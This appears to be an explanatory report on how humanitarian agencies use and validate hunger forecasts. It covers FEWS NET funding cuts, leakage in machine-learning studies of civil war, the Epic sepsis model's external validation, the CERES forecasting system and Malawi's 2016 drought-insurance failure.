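The premise that information is scarce has better support, and the quality of the information is also a problem. *Reinforcing data bias in crisis information management* (Paulus, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 managers and analysts working on the response in Yemen and an examination of 47 reports and datasets. It distinguishes random errors, which tend to cancel out over repeated measurements, from bias, which pushes every measurement the same way and so does not cancel out. It identifies four types of bias: political, accessibility, topical and sampling.

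They also found that bias grows as it passes between field offices, headquarters and donors. Field offices collect the data, headquarters use them to assign staff and money, and donors use the resulting reports to choose which crises to fund. If surveyors can't reach a district, little need appears in the records, so the district gets little money and has even fewer staff to carry out a survey the next year.

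The usual advice is to check a model against other sources, but agreement between them is reassuring only if their errors are independent. If a developer trained the model on the same surveys that analysts use in their field reports, the model and the reports may agree about an unreachable district and both be wrong.

Aid organisations have also had less information to consult since 2025. FEWS NET went offline that January after President Trump's stop-work orders, according to GBH's *In 1985 famine led to Live Aid and a U.S. alert plan* (2025). The interruption lasted through June and affected two of the year's three regular assessment cycles, as Farming Portal's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* reports. The network then resumed work, and its management began moving from USAID, the US aid agency, to the State Department, according to Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID's flagship famine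 warning system, is back online*.

FEWS NET's return was only partial, because in the summer of 2026 it paused its reporting on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, three countries where the US had cut aid. According to Bouscaren, the State Department said at the end of August that reporting would resume in September. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official, suspected that the government did not want its own system to document the damage from the cuts. The State Department said that coverage had always changed with need, policy priorities, access and cost.

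FEWS NET faced a more serious setback in late November. It was about to halt its reporting for lack of money, according to Reuters' *US famine monitor to halt reporting as funding shortfall hits staff* (2026). Six people told Reuters that more than half of the field workers would lose their jobs by the end of the year. State Department officials said they did not intend to close the network. As of early December 2026, FEWS NET still exists but may be unable to publish regular reports.

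The timing is bad. Reuters described the December report as critical for Sudan, Yemen, South Sudan and Somalia. A day later, two UN agencies warned that hunger would worsen significantly in 16 places over the next six months, with the gravest threats in those four countries and northern Nigeria (Schoenthaler, 2026, *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase*).

The cuts also weakened the IPC, which depends on survey data from charities, many of them with US funding. According to Devex's *Will the world's next famine go unseen?*, Action Against Hunger said the cuts were limiting its support for the IPC and would probably hamper its field surveys. Sudan's government had suspended its participation in the IPC.

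Aid agencies still have sources other than FEWS NET, including the IPC and the World Food Programme's HungerMap. But warnings from many organisations may rest on less independent evidence than they appear to. ActionAid's director in Ethiopia told Context that charities, government bodies and international agencies all used FEWS NET's recommendations in their planning. An error in one widely used source can therefore reappear in many plans and look like a consensus.

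### Precise figures and models that staff cannot inspect

*Good intentions, unintended consequences* (Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 forecasting experts from universities, business, public health, humanitarian work and other fields about the harm forecasts can do. One expert said that people tend to look only at the single predicted figure and "discard the uncertainty bounds that are around it". Another said that a single figure makes a forecast seem much more certain than it is.

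Planners who ignore a forecast's range often miss information they need. Suppose a model predicts that 40,000 people in a district will need food, with a likely range of 15,000 to 90,000. A planner who remembers only the first number will buy food for 40,000 people and have no plan for feeding 90,000.

Two remarks from interviews show that some forecasters have seen this habit, but not how common it is. The interviewees were also forecasting experts describing how other people use the results. The finding that anchoring affects even crisis experts gives some independent support.

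People who overlook a forecast's uncertainty aren't always to blame, because some forecasts don't show it. Users of the Honduran trigger, for example, receive only an average, without a range. Some researchers want to make uncertainty part of the decision. In *Confidence-Sensitive Anticipatory Responses to Cyclone Kenneth*, Bradley, Frigg and Meltzer (2026) tested a decision tool that takes account of confidence. They worked out how it might have guided early action before that storm.

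Aid staff probably can't inspect the model, but this matters less than it seems. Paulus and colleagues note that many humanitarian organisations in poorer countries can't afford advanced statistics and handle much of their information in Excel and Google Sheets. Few of their staff could examine a machine-learning model, but for the same reason many of these offices don't use one, except when they rely on forecasts from elsewhere.

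Being able to inspect all the data also doesn't guarantee correct results. The analysts in The Hague could open every row of their own files and ask their neighbours for the rest, but they still presented the wrong totals.

Aid staff need a record of a model's performance more than they need access to its code. A farmer, for example, can make good use of a rainfall forecast without understanding atmospheric physics if she knows how often such forecasts have been right in her valley. Staff who have neither the record nor the code have no sound basis for deciding how far to trust the model.

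### Smaller budgets and cheaper forecasts

Systems that rely on analysts are expensive. FEWS NET cost USAID about $64 million in 2024, according to Michigan Public (2025). Andrew Natsios, a former head of USAID, called this a pittance compared with the money and lives the system saved, and put US spending on humanitarian aid at $15 billion a year. The network cost about 0.4% of that, so it would have paid for itself if it made the rest of the spending about half a percent more effective.

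Governments made the cuts anyway. Devex's *As famine data dries up, can AI step in?* reports that, with no obvious way to replace the lost money and staff, artificial intelligence is "increasingly in the spotlight". It appeals financially because, once a developer has built a model, forecasting for one more district costs very little, whereas one more household survey costs nearly as much as the last.

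This evidence shows that agencies are interested in predictive models, but not that they have already replaced analysts with untested ones. The greater, less visible risk is that the cuts that make automated forecasts attractive could also end the surveys used to check them. A model that predicts IPC phases needs past classifications to learn from and new ones to test whether it still works. If the surveys stop, agencies could keep producing forecasts without a way to detect their errors.

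Still, the fair comparison for a model is whatever the agency would otherwise use. If no analyst is left to cover a district, the alternative to a mediocre model may be last year's figures or a guess. Good forecasts are valuable in places that are hard to reach. A former official told Bouscaren that FEWS NET's data helped USAID choose towns in Sudan's Nuba Mountains for food airdrops in 2024.

An agency that can't afford to respond also gains little from a better forecast, even if it judges the model well. Soon after the 2025 freeze, CNN reported that losing FEWS NET was having less effect on the ground than the halt to food aid. In Somalia, Konyndyk said, the World Food Programme had gone from feeding about two million people a month to feeding 350,000 on half rations. Arete News' *U.N. warns of deepening hunger as aid and prevention funds shrink* (2026) reports that UN agencies were struggling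 to pay for early intervention.

### The warnings before Somalia's famine

In the best-known failure before a famine, responders relied too little on forecasts. *The Price of Preparedness* (Labeille and Kirby, 2026) reports that forecasters issued increasingly dire warnings about Somalia for 11 months before the UN declared famine in July 2011, and that most of the international response came after the declaration. The UN has said the delay contributed to a death toll of nearly 260,000, half of them children under five.

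According to Save the Children's *Un pericoloso ritardo* ("a dangerous delay"), many people working in the region saw the crisis coming and tried to raise the alarm in January and February 2011, but they often could not persuade those higher up. Decision-makers were uncomfortable with forecasts and wanted hard data before acting. But hard data on a famine includes counts of malnourished and dying people, so much of the harm has happened by the time it is available.

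Somalia is a serious problem for the five-premise argument, because officials discounted the forecasts even though the decision was urgent. The conditions that lead one organisation to accept a forecast too easily may lead another to do nothing, especially when someone must approve a large payment before it can act.

Triggers are meant to reduce this kind of delay. Their supporters want officials to settle arguments about evidence in advance, so they don't have to repeat them while a crisis is developing. Triggers have not yet changed much of the aid system. Less than half a percent of humanitarian funding is anticipatory, according to Labeille and Kirby, so forecasts influence far more money through officials' ordinary judgement than through automatic rules.

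### Committing to a forecast in advance

Pre-commitment means deciding in advance, while there is time to think, that a particular forecast will release a particular sum. This is different from over-reliance, because an agency can bind itself to a well-tested model without relying on it too much. Officials can also over-rely on a model without any binding rule, if they believe whatever number it produces.

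Reasonable reliance on a forecast and over-reliance can look identical on the day of the decision, since in both cases somebody pays because a figure crossed a threshold. They differ in whether anyone examined the model beforehand and compared it with the alternative.

That alternative is how people actually behave without a trigger, not how an ideal committee would. The earlier model issues 100 warnings, of which 40 are right, and misses ten crises. If acting costs $1 million and avoids a loss of $4 million, an agency that acts on every warning faces a total cost of $140 million.

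Now suppose a committee reviews each warning instead. It correctly rejects 40 of the 60 false alarms, but deliberates for so long that it acts in time on only 20 of the 40 real crises. It spends $40 million and suffers $120 million in avoidable losses, and the total of $160 million is higher than under the automatic rule. If it had acted in time on 30 of the real crises, the total would have been $130 million, which is lower than under the rule. In this example, the committee does better than the rule only if it acts in time on at least 27 of the 40 real crises.

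The case for committing in advance to act on a model's forecast depends on how good the model is and how much delay or indecision the commitment removes. The example of Somalia suggests that delay can be very harmful, but it can't show that any particular model is good enough to replace human judgement.

### Was Turkana a waste?

Committing to act on forecasts also costs money when no action follows. In Turkana, in northern Kenya, eight staff of the International Rescue Committee (IRC) spent six months preparing to pay families ahead of a drought or flood. They registered 1,300 households and monitored the government's forecasts, which never reached the threshold for payment, so no family received cash. The programme cost roughly $112,000, or about $86 for each registered household. Labeille and Kirby ask whether this was a waste or a reasonable price for being able to act.

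They describe the disaster as one that "never came". If so, the trigger was correct, with neither a false alarm nor a miss. The $112,000 was the cost of being ready, which has to be judged over many seasons.

Suppose that preparing costs *K* each season, that the trigger is met with probability *q*, and that each activation brings a net gain *G* compared with helping the same families later. Preparing pays when

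*q* × *G* > *K*

If the trigger were met once in three seasons, each activation would have to bring a gain of more than $336,000, or about $258 per household. If it were met once in five seasons, the gain would have to be more than about $431 per household. If half the activations were false alarms that brought no net gain, the others would have to bring twice as much. Reusing the household lists and payment arrangements would lower the cost after the first season, which would reduce the gain required.

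On this evidence, the IRC was not wrong to bind itself to a forecast. It withheld the cash when the agreed warning sign did not appear, which is part of what a trigger is for. The commitment would have been a mistake if the threshold would also have gone unmet in a real drought, as happened at first with Malawi's drought insurance in 2016, and one season without a drought can't rule that out.

Before committing to a trigger, an agency needs to know how often it would have been met in past years, how often a crisis followed, and how many crises it would have missed. These figures should come from the area where the agency will use the trigger and from years that were not used to set the threshold. If the money is meant to prevent hunger, the figures should show how well the trigger predicts hunger, not just rainfall.

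The agency also needs to know what the model leaves out. Fighting or a sudden rise in food prices won't set off a drought trigger, so the agency needs another way to release money for those emergencies. It is also sensible to let the agency suspend a payment if the data are plainly faulty. But a general right to reconsider payments would bring back the delay that the trigger was meant to remove.

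The Honduran plan met only part of this standard in 2025. Without data on drought impacts, the Centre for Humanitarian Data could tell donors how often to expect to pay, but not how often the payment would come before a harmful drought. The comparison with recorded disasters for 2026 began to fill that gap. Committing a small sum on incomplete evidence can be a reasonable way to learn, if somebody records the misses as well as the successes. Committing much larger sums on the same evidence would be over-reliance, even if every party had agreed to the rule in advance.

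## What external validation is and what its absence hides

*Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security* (Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues, 2026) reports that machine learning is already improving the data collection, monitoring and forecasting behind hunger warnings. An agency still has to know how good a particular model is, and often the only available figure comes from the people who built it. For example, researchers at IFPRI, a food-policy institute, have a model that forecasts acute food insecurity up to a year ahead. According to Devex, it correctly identified 94.1% of one group of cases in published IPC estimates.

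That is a high figure, but a planner can't judge it without knowing whether the researchers had already used those cases to build the model, how many false alarms the model raised, and how well the persistence baseline would have done. This baseline is the simple forecast that the next period will be like the present one, and it can be hard to beat because hunger often lasts for months.

### Old data, new data and the future

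Internal validation means testing a model on data from the same source as the data used to build it. The usual method is cross-validation. A developer with records from 100 districts might divide them into five groups of 20, build the model on four groups, test it on the fifth, and rotate until every group has been the test. This catches a model that has only memorised its examples, because it will do badly on the group left out. But all 100 districts come from the same survey, in the same country and the same years, so a good score can't show that the model would work anywhere else.

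External validation means testing a finished model on data from places, periods or populations that were not used to build it. For example, a model built on harvests up to 2020 could be tested on those from 2021 to 2024. If it does well, the patterns it relies on lasted at least that long. Similarly, a model built in Kenya could be tested in Somalia, and one built on data from settled farmers could be tested on families in displacement camps. Each result applies only to the change tested, so a model that passes in later Kenyan seasons may still fail in Somalia.

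The model has to be finished before the test. If a developer sees a poor result on data from Somalia, adjusts the model and tests it again on the same data, those data have become part of the model's development.

Prospective validation means recording forecasts before the outcome is known and scoring them afterwards. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that tested conflict forecasts this way. According to one team's account, *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), entrants had to forecast the number of battle-related deaths in each country for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They also submitted forecasts for 2018 to 2023, when the deaths had already happened. Knowing how those earlier wars went could have influenced an entrant's choices, even unintentionally,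 an advantage nobody had for the later period.

Prospective validation is the hardest of these tests to cheat, but it is slow, and its results are harder to interpret when people act on the forecasts. Suppose a model predicts a crisis, the agency sends food, and families stay out of Phase 3. The forecast was useful and may have been correct, but it is scored as a false alarm, because comparing forecasts with outcomes can't distinguish a crisis that aid prevented from one that was never going to happen.

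An independent evaluation is a test run by people who neither built the model nor gain from its success, as in *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network*. It doesn't have to use new data. An outsider can rerun the developer's code on the developer's own records, which may expose mistakes but can't show how the model performs elsewhere. Developers can test their own model in a new country and report the result honestly, but they can also leave out a country where it failed, and readers would have no way to notice.

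### Few crises and many indicators

A model overfits when it matches chance patterns in its past data that will not recur. The risk is greatest when there are few crises to learn from and many possible explanations for them.

Suppose a district has records for ten seasons, each marked as a crisis or not. A developer screens 1,000 yes-or-no indicators that are as unrelated to hunger as coin tosses. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten seasons by luck, so there is a 62% chance that at least one will. That indicator would look like a perfect predictor, but it would be right only about half the time in future seasons. With 20 seasons of records, the chance that at least one indicator matches every season falls to about 0.1%.

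Humanitarian records are often short. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz (2022) note in *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people* that by March 2021 the UN's migration agency had completed 120 rounds of displacement tracking in Iraq but only five in the Philippines. The agency collects more data where an emergency is more pressing, so a developer can have plenty of past data for one country and almost none for another.

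They also list choices that the developer of a displacement model has to make, including whom to count, how far ahead to forecast, how to fill gaps in the data, how to cross-validate, and which error measure and benchmark to use. Five choices with three options each would produce 243 versions of the model. A developer who tries all 243 and reports the one with the best test score has overfitted to the test, even if every version was individually sound.

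A test is also weaker when its data contain few crises. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) re-examined a civil-war model by Blair and Sambanis, who had reported an AUC of 0.85 on test data with only 11 outbreaks of war. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen case where the event happened higher than one where it didn't. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. With so few wars, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, so the model could be mediocre or excellent. It was not significantly better than the other models Blair and Sambanis had compared it with.

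Cross-validation can overstate a model's accuracy, even with thousands of records, if the developer splits them at random. For example, suppose a developer has monthly hunger data for 100 districts and randomly puts 80% of the records into training. For any month in the test, there is a 96% chance that the training data includes the month before or after in the same district. Hunger changes slowly, so the model can score well by filling in a gap between two known months, which is impossible in a real forecast because the following month hasn't happened yet.

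Testing a model on districts that neighbour those in its training data also inflates its score, because neighbouring districts share rainfall, markets and armed groups. The remedy is to hold back whole years or regions from training and test on those. The score usually drops, and the lower figure is closer to the accuracy an agency will get in use.

### Leakage and the prediction of civil war

Random splitting is one form of leakage, which gives a model information during testing that it would not have when making a real forecast. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. A hunger model could have the same fault if its inputs included the tonnes of food aid delivered in the month it was predicting. Agencies deliver that food because people are already hungry.

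Civil war was a good subject for a check because political scientists had come to believe that complex machine-learning models predicted it far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. Kapoor and Narayanan's search found 124 papers. They reviewed the code for the 12 that were about predicting civil war, included tests on separate data, and came with complete code and data.

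They found errors in four of the 12 papers, the only four that claimed complex models were better. All four appeared in leading political science journals. In the first, Muchlinski and colleagues filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Two later papers reused a filled-in dataset incorrectly. The fourth included variables that were stand-ins for civil war itself.

Filling in missing data can give a model part of the answer it is being tested on. Suppose a country's income for 1998 is missing, and a program estimates it from every other column in the table, including the one that records whether war broke out. The estimate will tend to be lower for countries that went to war. In the test, the model receives that estimate as if it were ordinary economic data, even though it partly reflects the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

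Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and ran the models again. In three of the papers, the complex models were no better than logistic regression. In the fourth, by Wang, the complex models' lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

This independent evaluation used no new data. It showed that the published comparisons were wrong, but it could not show how well the corrected models would forecast a future war. Nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers, which is worrying for humanitarian models whose code and data are private. The four papers with the errors were also the ones with the impressive results. Leakage nearly always raises a score, so when a complicated model beats every rival by a wide margin, leakage is one of the first explanations to rule out.

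The reanalysis is now old and covered models published between 2016 and 2019. It does not establish that machine learning can't predict war. On their Princeton University website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan write that a failure of this kind means the evidence for a claim is insufficient, though the claim may still be true. They also don't regard such failures as a sign of carelessness, and Narayanan admits to several in earlier work.

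The problem extends well beyond political science. The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields, and by May 2024 the website listed 648 papers in 30 fields. Part of the growth must come from people looking harder. The two researchers also helped produce a reporting checklist, which they introduced in AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*. In the VIEWS contest for conflict forecasters, the organisers score forecasts made before the months they cover, which prevents the most direct way an outcome can leak into a model.

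### The sepsis alarm that failed in Michigan

The best-documented failure of a model in a new setting comes from medicine. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that scored every patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had built and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, so a shortage of data does not explain the failure.

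Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on their own hospital's records, from December 2018 to October 2019. They published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. At the alert threshold they examined, the 38,455 hospital stays divided up as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
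| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors had treated many patients with sepsis promptly without its help. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 patients it flagged.

Its AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

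Much of the gap came from what each side counted as a correct prediction. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The original model also used antibiotics as an input, which resembles the leakage in the blood-pressure study. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores produced after treatment had begun. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over definitions.

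Testing hunger models against IPC phases is a concern because an IPC phase is a professional judgement. The IPC's guidance allows a wide range of classifications for the same indicators, and analysts weigh those indicators differently from place to place. A model that scores well against IPC phases is good at predicting what analysts will conclude, which isn't quite the same as predicting hunger, though it is useful when donors act on those conclusions.

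Epic replied that a higher threshold would have suited doctors and nurses better because it would produce fewer false alarms. It would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than the 67% of cases it already missed, and changing the threshold would not have improved its poor ranking of patients.

A model's result at one hospital may not show how it performs at others. Outside tests of the first Epic model have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The Michigan figure was in the lower part of that range. A hospital that had read only the most favourable study, or only the Michigan one, would have misjudged how the model performs in general.

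Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four US health systems, using 227,091 patient encounters and scores the model produced in real time. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. Epic's own tests, which were closer than before to the way hospitals use the model, had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside researchers broadly confirmed the developer's figure.

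The second version still raises many false alarms. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Georgia. With the same model, Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

Wong and colleagues also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients became ill within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against using the model's scores for such patients. All four systems had adjusted the model beforehand, so the results don't apply to hospitals that skip that step. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

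### Conditions that change after training

Four health systems in one rich country needed different thresholds for the same model, even though they all used the same records software. Conditions in humanitarian work vary far more, and they can change quickly in a single place.

Distribution change occurs when the cases a model is used on are no longer like the ones it was trained on. For example, a model trained before the cuts to food aid in Somalia would have learned how much hunger followed a drought when far more people were receiving food. After the cuts, the same rainfall would probably lead to more hunger than the model predicted. The difference would not necessarily show up in its rainfall or price data, and its old test scores would stay the same.

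Testing a model on later years detects this kind of change only if it happened before or during those years. A validation therefore loses value over time, and does so fastest after a large shock, when field surveys are also most likely to stop.

### Flattering cases and missing failures

A developer can also make a model look good by choosing favorable test cases, even if the code has no errors. Kapoor and Narayanan describe research on diagnosing autism that excluded borderline cases, although these are often the hardest to diagnose. The humanitarian equivalent is to test a model on famous famines. Their warning signs have since been well documented, but nobody has compiled similar records for the many bad seasons that ended without a famine. A test made up only of famines can reveal misses but not false alarms.

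Organisations also run tests that outsiders never see. If 30 teams each try a rule that is no better than a coin toss on four past seasons, about two of them will get all four seasons right. Those two can show a donor a perfect record, while the other 28 probably won't write a report. The two teams may be honest and may not know that the others exist.

Publication can make this worse. Kapoor and Narayanan point to research which found that scholars more often cite findings that fail to replicate than findings that hold up. Nobody seems to have counted the models that humanitarian agencies have tried and quietly dropped, so the size of the problem in this field is unknown. A reader who finds ten published successes and no published failures should still assume that some failures went unpublished.

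### CERES and its four famines

In March 2026 a system called CERES began forecasting hunger in 43 high-risk countries. Every week it estimates the probability that each country will be in IPC Phase 3 or worse, Phase 4 or worse, or famine 90 days later, according to its project page, *Calibrated Early-warning and Risk Estimation System*. It combines data on rainfall, vegetation, conflict, food consumption and cereal prices with existing IPC phase classifications.

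CERES uses the same kind of formula as logistic regression, except that its developer chose the weights by hand. Take a region already in Phase 3, with a score of 0.50 for its current phase, 0.45 for overall stress, and zero for everything else. For Phase 3 or worse, the calculation is

−2.10 + (5.80 × 0.45) + (2.40 × 0.50) = 1.71

The formula then converts 1.71 into a probability, 1 / (1 + *e*^−1.71), which is 85%. If the developer had made the weight on overall stress 20% smaller, the result would have been 77%. Both figures would look equally precise on a screen. When the developer varied the weights by 20%, four of the 43 countries moved to a different alert level.

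The developer first ran CERES on four past crises that had reached Phase 4 or 5, and it gave its highest alert for all of them. It scored 0.0066 on the Brier score, against 0.0494 for persistence. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is each forecast probability and *o* is the outcome. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

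All four crises happened, so *o* is 1 each time and each forecast's error is its shortfall from 100%. Four forecasts of 91.9% would each fall short by 0.081, giving an average squared error of 0.0066. CERES therefore did as well as a forecaster who gave each crisis a probability of about 92%, while persistence did as well as one who gave each about 78%. CERES's average squared error was 87% lower than persistence's.

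This win is weak evidence, because a program that printed "100%" for every country in every week would have scored a perfect 0 on the same test. All four cases were crises, so the Brier score rewards whichever system gives the highest probabilities. Even if the test had included quiet seasons, catching four crises out of four would be weak evidence, since a system that catches only half of all crises would catch four in a row about once in 16 tries.

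The test was not fair, because the developer knew about these four crises when choosing the weights. The developer acknowledges this, calling the results in-sample sanity checks, and does not claim that they predict future performance. The developer chose the four crises for the completeness of their data, which is reasonable but leaves out places with poor data, where many of the worst crises happen.

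CERES also has an AUC of 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.00) on about 17 records that the developer set aside from a collection of 87 past IPC changes. The developer calls that range consistent with chance, which is slightly too harsh because the range excludes 0.5, the AUC expected by chance. But the developer had drawn on the same 87 records when setting the weights, so the 17 were never properly separate. The developer rightly advises against treating the 0.84 as evidence of skill.

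### The public record of forecasts

The more valuable part of CERES is its commitment to prospective validation. It stamps each forecast with the time and a unique code, then stores it in a public archive that records every change. Anyone with an earlier copy of the archive could spot an altered forecast. After 90 days, CERES compares the forecast with the IPC's findings and publishes a grade, whether the forecast was right or wrong. If the developer follows this procedure, it can't pick flattering cases or hide failures.

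The first results were due in May 2026. By early December, about 27 weekly rounds should have passed the 90-day mark, or around 1,160 country forecasts for each level of hunger. The developer planned to submit a paper with the results in the second half of the year, but does not appear to have published any overall scores. It is therefore still unknown whether CERES beats persistence on forecasts made in advance.

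Once the 1,160 forecasts are scored, they will provide far fewer than 1,160 independent tests, because forecasts issued a week apart for the same country cover nearly the same 90 days. A year has about four separate 90-day periods, so 43 countries provide roughly 172 distinct tests a year from more than 2,200 weekly forecasts. The IPC also updates many countries irregularly, so some forecasts will have no new finding to compare against. The developer expects a full check of calibration to take 12 to 24 months. For famine it will probably take much longer, because famines are rare.

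The mix of countries also affects a model's score. A sample CERES entry for Sudan, dated 3 March 2026, gives a 97% probability of Phase 3 or worse, 72% of Phase 4 or worse and 18% of famine. Sudan was already in a severe crisis, so forecasting a high probability of Phase 3 or worse took no special skill. A record full of forecasts like that would have an excellent Brier score but be of little help to a planner. CERES needs to do better than persistence in the cases where conditions changed, because those are the informative ones.

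CERES is free for humanitarian and academic use, but its developer's company, Northflow Technologies, sells subscriptions, so the developer has a commercial interest in a good record. The same person designed the system, set its weights, chose the past crises and judged the results. The developer acknowledges this weakness and plans to have outside food-security specialists review the weights before revising them.

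The CERES record is prospective but not yet independent. For it to become independent, someone with no stake in the system must download the archive and score the forecasts, which the public format makes fairly easy. None of this is a reason to think the record is false, and the developer has been more candid about the system's limits than many larger organisations are about theirs.

### When 40% means 15%

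Until someone does that, nobody knows whether a crisis follows 40% of the time when CERES gives a probability of 40%. The same is true of any model without such a record, and a gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency can cost a lot of money.

The agency in the earlier example spends $1 million on early action to avoid a loss of $4 million, so it acts whenever the probability of a crisis is above 25%. If its model gives a probability of 40% on 20 occasions, the agency spends $20 million. It expects to avoid $32 million in losses from eight crises, for a net gain of $12 million. But if the true frequency is 15%, there will be about three crises. The agency will avoid $12 million in losses and end up $8 million worse off than if it had done nothing.

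A good AUC would not have warned the agency. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can overstate every probability and still rank the districts perfectly. The Brier score does pick up the error. If a model gives the probability *p* when the true frequency is *q*, its expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first part is uncertainty that a forecaster can remove only with better information, and the second is the penalty for a wrong probability. When *q* is 15%, a forecast of 15% scores 0.1275. A forecast of 40% adds a penalty of 0.0625, for a total of 0.19.

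The agency could also count how many crises follow the model's 40% forecasts. If the 40% were correct, three or fewer crises would follow 20 such forecasts less than 2% of the time, so a count of three would be strong evidence that something was wrong with the model. Five forecasts would not be enough, because even if the 40% were correct, one crisis or none would follow about a third of the time.

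A trigger like the one in Honduras, which the UN set to activate about once in three years, would take about 60 years to produce 20 activations. Agencies can't wait that long to test it, so they have to pool results from many regions or use past seasons. Pooling works less well when the regions share the same weather, and past seasons are useful only if the developer hasn't already used them to build the model.

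## The Malawi drought insurance failure of 2016

In 2016 Malawi's drought insurance policy at first paid nothing after a ruined harvest, although the specialists who set up its model had fitted it to the country's past droughts. The model calculated that the drought had affected 20,594 people. The government, UN agencies and charities estimated that 6.5 million people needed food aid, according to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid.

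The insurer was African Risk Capacity (ARC), which African Union countries set up in 2012 to share the risk of drought. It consists of an agency that helps governments plan for disasters and a company that sells the policies. The UK and Germany provided most of its capital as interest-free loans.

### From rainfall to a payout

ARC sells index insurance, which pays when a calculated figure crosses an agreed value. ARC doesn't send someone to assess the damage, as an ordinary insurer would. This should make payouts faster, and policyholders can't increase them by exaggerating their losses.

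ARC calculates the figure with a program called Africa RiskView. African Risk Capacity's *Africa RiskView End of Season Report* sets out the steps:

1. The program takes satellite estimates of rainfall for each ten-day period. Each government picks the satellite dataset that best matches its own rain gauges.
2. It works out how much of the water needed by a chosen crop was available. The result is the Water Requirements Satisfaction Index, which is 100% if the crop got all the water it needed.
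3. If an area's index ends the season below a benchmark taken from recent years, the program counts a drought there. It estimates the number of people affected from the size of the shortfall and the vulnerability of the local population.
4. It converts that number into the cost of helping them. The policy pays if the national cost exceeds a threshold.

A working group of Malawian officials and aid agencies chose the settings with ARC's technical staff. They put the cost of helping one person at $42.

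Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million for the 2015/16 season. The threshold was a modelled cost of $58.58 million, or about 1.39 million people. Above it, Reeves calculates, the policy covered about 27% of the excess, up to a maximum of $30 million. If *N* is the number of people affected,

modelled cost = $42 × *N*

payout = 0.27 × (modelled cost − $58.58 million)

The payout could range from zero to $30 million. For 20,594 people affected, the modelled cost was about $0.9 million, so Malawi was due nothing. It would have received the maximum if the modelled number of people affected had been about 4 million.

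### The 2015/16 season

The rains started late, and long dry spells and unusual heat followed. e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), which the UK government commissioned, describes what happened next. Africa RiskView's mid-season report estimated that 4 million people would be affected, enough for a payout of almost the full $30 million. After several weeks of heavy rain, the estimate dropped to about 20,000. In April 2016, members of the working group refused to sign the end-of-season report because it did not match the ruined crops they could see.

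The government declared an emergency that month. The needs assessment in May found food shortages in 24 of the country's 28 districts, with the south worst affected. The model had placed all 20,594 people in two districts in the central region.

Basis risk is the gap between an index and the real loss, and every index policy carries some. Part of the gap in Malawi was deliberate, because Africa RiskView is meant to isolate the effect of one season's poor rain, whereas the assessment counted everyone who would lack food for any reason. Malawi had nearly emptied its grain reserve after a bad harvest in 2015, and in May 2016 maize cost over 60% more than its three-year average for that time of year. Even a perfect drought index might therefore have given a figure well below 6.5 million, but the difference in scope can't plausibly explain a figure more than 300 times smaller.

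ARC and the working group checked fields in three districts in April and May. ARC then hired a researcher from an agricultural centre in Malawi, who studied five districts and surveyed farmers across the country in August and September. In November ARC announced a payout of $8.1 million. Reeves reports that the money arrived in January 2017, and e-Pact reports that the treasury did not transfer it to an account from which it could be spent until March. Malawi had planned to receive any payout in May 2016 and start distributing food by August.

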